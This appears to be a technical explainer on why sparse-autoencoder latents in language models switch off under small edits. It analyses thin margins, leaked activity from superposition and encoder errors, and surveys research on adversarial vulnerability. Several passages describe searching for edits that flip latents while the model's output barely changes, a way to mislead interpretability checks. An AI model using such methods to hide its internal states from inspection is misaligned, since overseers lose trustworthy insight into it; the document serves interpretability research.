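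Here are three invented JumpReLU latents, all active on the same business headline:

| | Layoffs | Company names | Prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 3.0 | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| Cutoff | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Margin | 2.0 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Mean change under rewording | −0.4 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Standard deviation of the change | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Expected to turn off under rewording | 2% | 38% | 11% |
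| Length of the longest gradient | 4.0 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Estimated embedding change needed | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The latent for company names is the most fragile by raw margin, and the one for prices is the safest. When the latents are ranked by rewording, company names is still the most fragile, but layoffs is the safest because the score for prices varies so much. Ranking by gradient reverses the rewording order. Layoffs is then the easiest to flip and company names the hardest, because no small embedding change moves the score for company names very far.

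To find out which ranking best predicts flips, the tester runs the search on latents from the whole range of each ranking, with the same KL limit for all, and calculates an AUROC for each predictor. Suppose the search turns off the latents for layoffs and prices but not the one for company names. The raw margin and the rewording estimate would both have an AUROC of 0, because each ranked the company-name latent as more fragile than either latent that flipped. The gradient estimate would have an AUROC of 1. A real comparison needs hundreds of latents, including some that every predictor ranks as unlikely to flip. Otherwise, the search can't find fragile latents that all the rankings missed.

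## Finding out why a latent flipped

Suppose a headline reports job cuts, and replacing one word in it switches off a latent for layoffs. There are four possible causes:

- **Concept change:** the new word changed what the headline says about layoffs, or how the model represents it.
- **Thin margin:** the latent was so close to its cutoff that even a tiny movement of the hidden state could flip it.
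- **Leakage:** the model's representation of layoffs stayed the same, but many small changes in unrelated features added up in the latent's score.
- **Encoder error:** the hidden state still holds the concept, but the SAE's encoder fails to pick it up.

Each cause makes different observations likely:

| Cause | Change in the latent's score | Probe for the same concept | Other signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
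| Concept change | any size | changes too | readers often agree that the concept has gone |
| Thin margin | no larger than under a synonym | hardly changes | many harmless edits flip the latent |
| Leakage | larger than under a synonym | hardly changes | no single latent takes over the concept |
| Encoder error | usually larger than under a synonym | hardly changes | another latent often takes over the concept |

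The causes can also combine. For example, a thin margin flips a latent only when something else moves the score a little.

### Thin margins and changed concepts

Huang and colleagues give a clear example of a thin margin. A rare latent in one of their GPT-2 SAEs ranked 128th on a text, the last place in the selection, with a score only 0.022 above the cutoff. After a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content, it ranked 155th and was off. Across 49 such losses among rare latents, the median rank afterwards was 158, still in the top 1.3% of the SAE's 12,288 latents. They leave open whether the lost latents stood for concepts that people would miss.

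When a latent flips because of a concept change, it matters whether the concept disappeared from the text or only from the hidden state. People would probably still read "Colgate mycelium cut workforce" as reporting job cuts. If the model no longer represents job cuts after reading it, a layoffs latent that turns off correctly reflects the hidden state, and the model made the error. The model's predictions would probably change too, so a KL limit should exclude many such flips.

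### How small changes add up

Leakage is easiest to understand in an imaginary model whose features are all known. Write $f_i$ for the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ for its direction, so that the hidden state $h$ is the sum of all the $f_i v_i$ plus a constant. The encoder score is linear in $h$. An edit that changes each strength by $\Delta f_i$ therefore changes the score of a latent with encoder row $w$ by

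$$\Delta a = \sum_i \Delta f_i\,(w^\top v_i)$$

The number $w^\top v_i$ is the overlap between feature $i$ and the encoder row. It should be large for the concept in the latent's label. When features outnumber dimensions, the overlaps with other features can't all be zero.

In another example, the headline doesn't mention layoffs, and the layoffs latent is off, with a score 0.5 below its cutoff. An edit leaves the layoffs feature unchanged but raises 400 other features by 0.05 each, and each of these has an overlap of 0.03 with the latent's encoder row. Each feature adds $0.05 \times 0.03 = 0.0015$ to the score, and together they add 0.6, which turns the latent on. With overlaps of −0.03, the same edit would lower the score by 0.6 and turn off a latent that had been 0.5 above its cutoff.

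An overlap of 0.03 is not unusual, since random directions in Gemma 2 9B typically overlap by about 1/60, or 0.017. But it is unusual for all 400 changes to push the score the same way. If each were equally likely to push it up or down, independently of the others, the total would typically be about 0.03, and the 0.5 needed to flip the latent would be nearly 17 standard deviations away. To reach 0.5, at least 367 of the 400 changes would have to push in the same direction.

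Ordinary rewording is very unlikely to flip a latent through leakage, but a search can look for tokens that do. Real features also don't change independently, so a name from computer code in the middle of a headline could shift hundreds of related features together. Leakage is therefore a more plausible explanation for flips found by search than for flips caused by synonyms.

The hidden state moves in this example too. If the 400 feature directions are perpendicular to each other, it moves by $0.05 \times \sqrt{400} = 1$ unit, which is twice the shortest distance that would flip a latent whose encoder row has length 1.

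A cutoff filters out small amounts of leakage. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that in toy models, a ReLU removes negative contributions and a negative bias removes small positive ones. An attacker can get past the filter by activating many overlapping features whose contributions have the same sign.

### Why a tester can't calculate this on a real model

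The calculation needs the strength and direction of every feature, and as Shi and colleagues point out, a trained network's features are usually unknown. Researchers estimate them with tools such as SAEs, so it is tempting to use the SAE's latents in place of the true features. With $d_i$ for the decoder column of latent $i$, and $\Delta e$ for the change in the part of the hidden state that the SAE fails to reconstruct, the score changes by exactly

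$$\Delta a = \sum_i \Delta z_i\,(w^\top d_i) + w^\top \Delta e$$

But this sum includes the latent that flipped. Suppose the layoffs latent in the example has a cutoff of 1, and its decoder column has an overlap of 1 with its own encoder row. When it turns on, its value rises from 0 to 1.1, so it contributes 1.1 to the sum. If the 400 other features rose from zero to 0.05, they are probably too weak to switch on latents of their own, so they contribute nothing. The reconstruction error contributes the remaining −0.5. The tester can see that a layoffs latent turned on, but the code doesn't show the 400 changes that caused it.

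Even knowing every feature's direction might not be enough to tell which features produced a hidden state. For example, if three features in two dimensions have directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, a hidden state of $(0.6, 0.8)$ could come from the third feature alone at strength 1, or from the first two at strengths 0.6 and 0.8. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) notes that several sparse combinations can produce the same state when a dictionary's directions overlap strongly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) similarly argue that as superposition gets denser, an SAE has to represent some strongly active features as activity in other features, or leave out weak ones.

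Researchers can calculate the true sum only where they chose the features themselves, as in artificial data.

### When the encoder misses the concept

The best-documented encoder errors come from feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a latent for tokens that start with S. It stayed off on the token "short", although a probe could identify the first letter from the hidden state and the model could spell the word. Another latent supplied the first-letter information instead. Its decoder column was about a fifth as well aligned with the probe's direction, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction.

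Training for sparsity encourages absorption because when one latent covers both "short" and "starts with S", a second doesn't need to activate. In the overlap calculation, absorption would probably appear as one large negative overlap that the encoder learned in training, whereas leakage comes from hundreds of small ones.

When a latent switches off, another doesn't always replace it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that in ReLU SAEs with fewer than about 50 active latents, the main latents for a first letter were active on only 9% to 70% of the tokens starting with that letter, and no other latent absorbed the rest. A concept can therefore be missing from the list of active latents while a probe still detects it in the hidden state.

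*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also gives a mathematical reason to expect some errors. It proves that an encoder as simple as a standard SAE's can't recover all the sparse codes that a more thorough method could recover from the same data. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that only a sufficiently flexible and well-trained encoder could close this gap. The proof covers the full range of possible codes, so a tester can't use it to determine whether a particular flip was an error.

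A tester can check a flip by keeping the SAE's decoder and replacing its encoder with a slower optimiser that searches for the best sparse code for each hidden state. If the optimiser keeps the layoffs latent on for both the original and the edited text, the flip was probably an encoder error. If the optimiser also turns the latent off, the result is harder to interpret, because Chaudhry and colleagues showed that even the best code can change sharply when the hidden state changes slightly.

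### Evidence that interference makes networks easy to perturb

The idea that leakage helps attackers goes back to the toy models that Elhage and colleagues studied in 2022. These models compress features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. Because the features interfere, an attacker can distort the reconstruction of one by changing the others. With input changes limited to a tenth of the average input's length, the models' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much this explains attacks on real networks, and there are other good theories of those attacks.

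Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, and those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. Vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs, probably because a ReLU filters out the negative interference within a pair. When they trained the networks on attacked inputs, superposition fell. The average interference in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) found that robust training makes networks drop more features, and that the dropped features have more interference than the ones kept.

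The evidence from real networks is weaker, because nobody can set their level of superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on ResNet18, an image classifier, and found lower reconstruction error for more robust versions, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the last group of layers, a strong attack with many steps raised the average number of active latents from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. Leakage could produce the larger increase, but so could a successful attack that makes the network represent a different object.

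In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found evidence against a simple link. They estimated the number of features in image classifiers from how evenly activity spreads across an SAE's latents. Training on attacked images made the networks more robust, but it raised the estimate by up to a factor of two on two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Their measure and Gorton and Lewis's both depend on how well an SAE recovers the features, so neither result is conclusive.

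The best-controlled evidence comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues' *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first posted in 2025). They built small classifiers that had to represent many classes in few dimensions. They calculated the best attack from the overlaps between class directions, and a gradient search found attacks that pointed almost the same way, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the class directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

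Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition suffices to make a network vulnerable to attack, but have not shown that it is necessary. In one of their larger image classifiers, which had ten classes, they widened the layer before the output from two dimensions to ten. The correlation between the pattern of an attack and the overlaps of the class directions fell from 0.89 to 0.16, so interference between those directions mattered much less. Yet accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Interference in earlier layers may explain the remaining vulnerability, or the cause may be something else. Shi and colleagues, reviewing this research, also consider it unresolved whether superposition is necessary for vulnerability in deep networks and how often it is the cause.

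These attacks all count as successful because they damage the network's output, but a flip test searches for edits that leave the output nearly unchanged. Applying the attack results to flips is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, because leaked activity can distort any weighted sum of the hidden state, including a latent's score. The model's later layers don't use the SAE's encoder rows, so they may filter out leakage that the encoder doesn't.

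A wide SAE may have this problem even when the model doesn't. Its encoder rows far outnumber the dimensions of the model's activations, so they can't all be perpendicular, even if Cammarata is right that networks use little superposition. But none of these experiments measured latents flipping while predictions stayed the same.

### Comparing the score change with the margin

A tester can start with $\delta$, the change in the hidden state at the position and layer that the SAE reads. The length of $\delta$ is how far the state moved, $w^\top\delta$ is how much the latent's score changed as a result, and the margin is how much the score had to change for the latent to flip. Measuring all three on harmless rewordings of the same text gives a baseline for comparison.

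In the ranking example, the invented layoffs latent had a margin of 2.0, and rewording changed its score by −0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If an edit lowers the score by 2.4, that is 2.5 standard deviations below the average change, so a thin margin is a poor explanation for the flip. The invented latent for company names had a margin of 0.6, an average change of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.0. A drop of 0.7 would turn it off and is well within the normal range, so there is little point in looking for anything special about the new word.

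For a TopK latent, the tester should also check whether the latent's own score fell or a competitor's rose. If the latent's score hardly changed, the tester should look for what raised the competitor's score.

### Probing for the same concept

If a thin margin doesn't explain a flip, the next step is to train a probe on the concept in the latent's label. Li and colleagues' broad probes can't show whether the hidden state still represents layoffs. A layoffs probe needs examples with and without layoffs, and some of each should contain out-of-place words. Otherwise an odd token might cause errors in the probe as easily as in the latent.

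Let $p$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The change in the latent's score then splits into two parts:

$$w^\top\delta = (w^\top p)(p^\top\delta) + w^\top\big(\delta - p\,(p^\top\delta)\big)$$

The first part comes from movement along the probe's direction and the second from everything else. Suppose the score fell by 2.4 and $w^\top p$ is 0.8. If the state moved by −2.5 along $p$, that accounts for 2.0 of the fall, and the concept probably did change. If it moved by only −0.1, that accounts for 0.08, and nearly all of the fall came from the second part. If $w^\top p$ is close to zero, the latent hardly responds to the probe's direction, and its label may be wrong.

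The split depends on the probe, whose direction may separate the two sets of examples without being the one the model uses for the concept. The calculation is therefore worth repeating with the difference between the two sets' average hidden states in place of the probe's direction.

If the probe still detects the concept, the tester can check whether another latent now represents it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, compares the hidden state's projection on the probe's direction with the amount the active latents contribute to it. Suppose the projection stays at 5.0 after the edit, while the layoffs latent's contribution drops from 4.0 to zero. If a different latent now contributes at least 2.0, it meets the 40% threshold that *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* uses for absorption, and this suggests an encoder error.

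If no latent took over, leakage and other encoder errors are hard to tell apart. The slower optimiser may not separate them, because it could also attribute some of the leaked activity to the right features. On a real model, researchers therefore mostly have to diagnose leakage by ruling out other causes.

### Restoring the hidden state at one position at a time

The checks so far use only the position that the SAE reads. To find out how the edit affected it, a tester can undo the edit's effect at one position at a time:

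1. Run the original text and save its hidden states at every layer.
2. Run the edited text, but at one layer and one position, put the saved hidden state back.
3. Let the remaining layers run up to the SAE, and check whether the latent returns to its original status.
4. Repeat for the other layers and for every position from the edit onwards.

With 30 tokens, an edit at the fifth and an SAE at layer 30, there are 26 positions from the edit onward and 29 earlier layers. Testing each combination takes 754 runs, or about 15 seconds at the earlier rate of about 50 candidates per second. If the edit added a token, later positions need the same shift as in the KL comparison.

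Restoring the edited position right after the embedding undoes the whole edit, so it always works and doesn't help identify the cause. Restoring it at intermediate layers is more informative. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work in which changing hidden states in the middle layers was more effective at flipping the sentiment of a model's output, so those layers are a sensible place to start.

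Suppose the target latent in the Colgate headline stands for layoffs. If it turns back on when the tester restores the state at "workforce", then "mycelium" changed how the model represented the word that carries the concept, which is evidence for a concept change. If the latent turns back on only when the tester restores the state at "mycelium", the new word affected the final position more directly, either through its meaning or through leakage. If restoring one position at a time never turns the latent back on, the effect is spread over several positions.

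The mixed run combines hidden states from two different texts, which may produce a state the model would never reach on its own. A useful control is to repeat the procedure with a synonym that didn't flip the latent. If restoring a position then flips the latent, the mixing itself is disturbing it.

These checks would be particularly useful for the latent that responds to words like "hurled", which turned off at "hurled" after the "Mesozoic" edit. Its activation was near its recorded maximum before the edit, so a thin margin is unlikely to explain the change. If a probe for sudden movement also changed at "hurled", the model had probably come to represent the word differently, and it was correct for the latent to turn off. If the probe didn't change, and restoring the state at "Mesozoic" in a middle layer brought the latent back, the likely cause would be leakage or an encoder error. That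 would be a reason to distrust the latent's label on unusual text.
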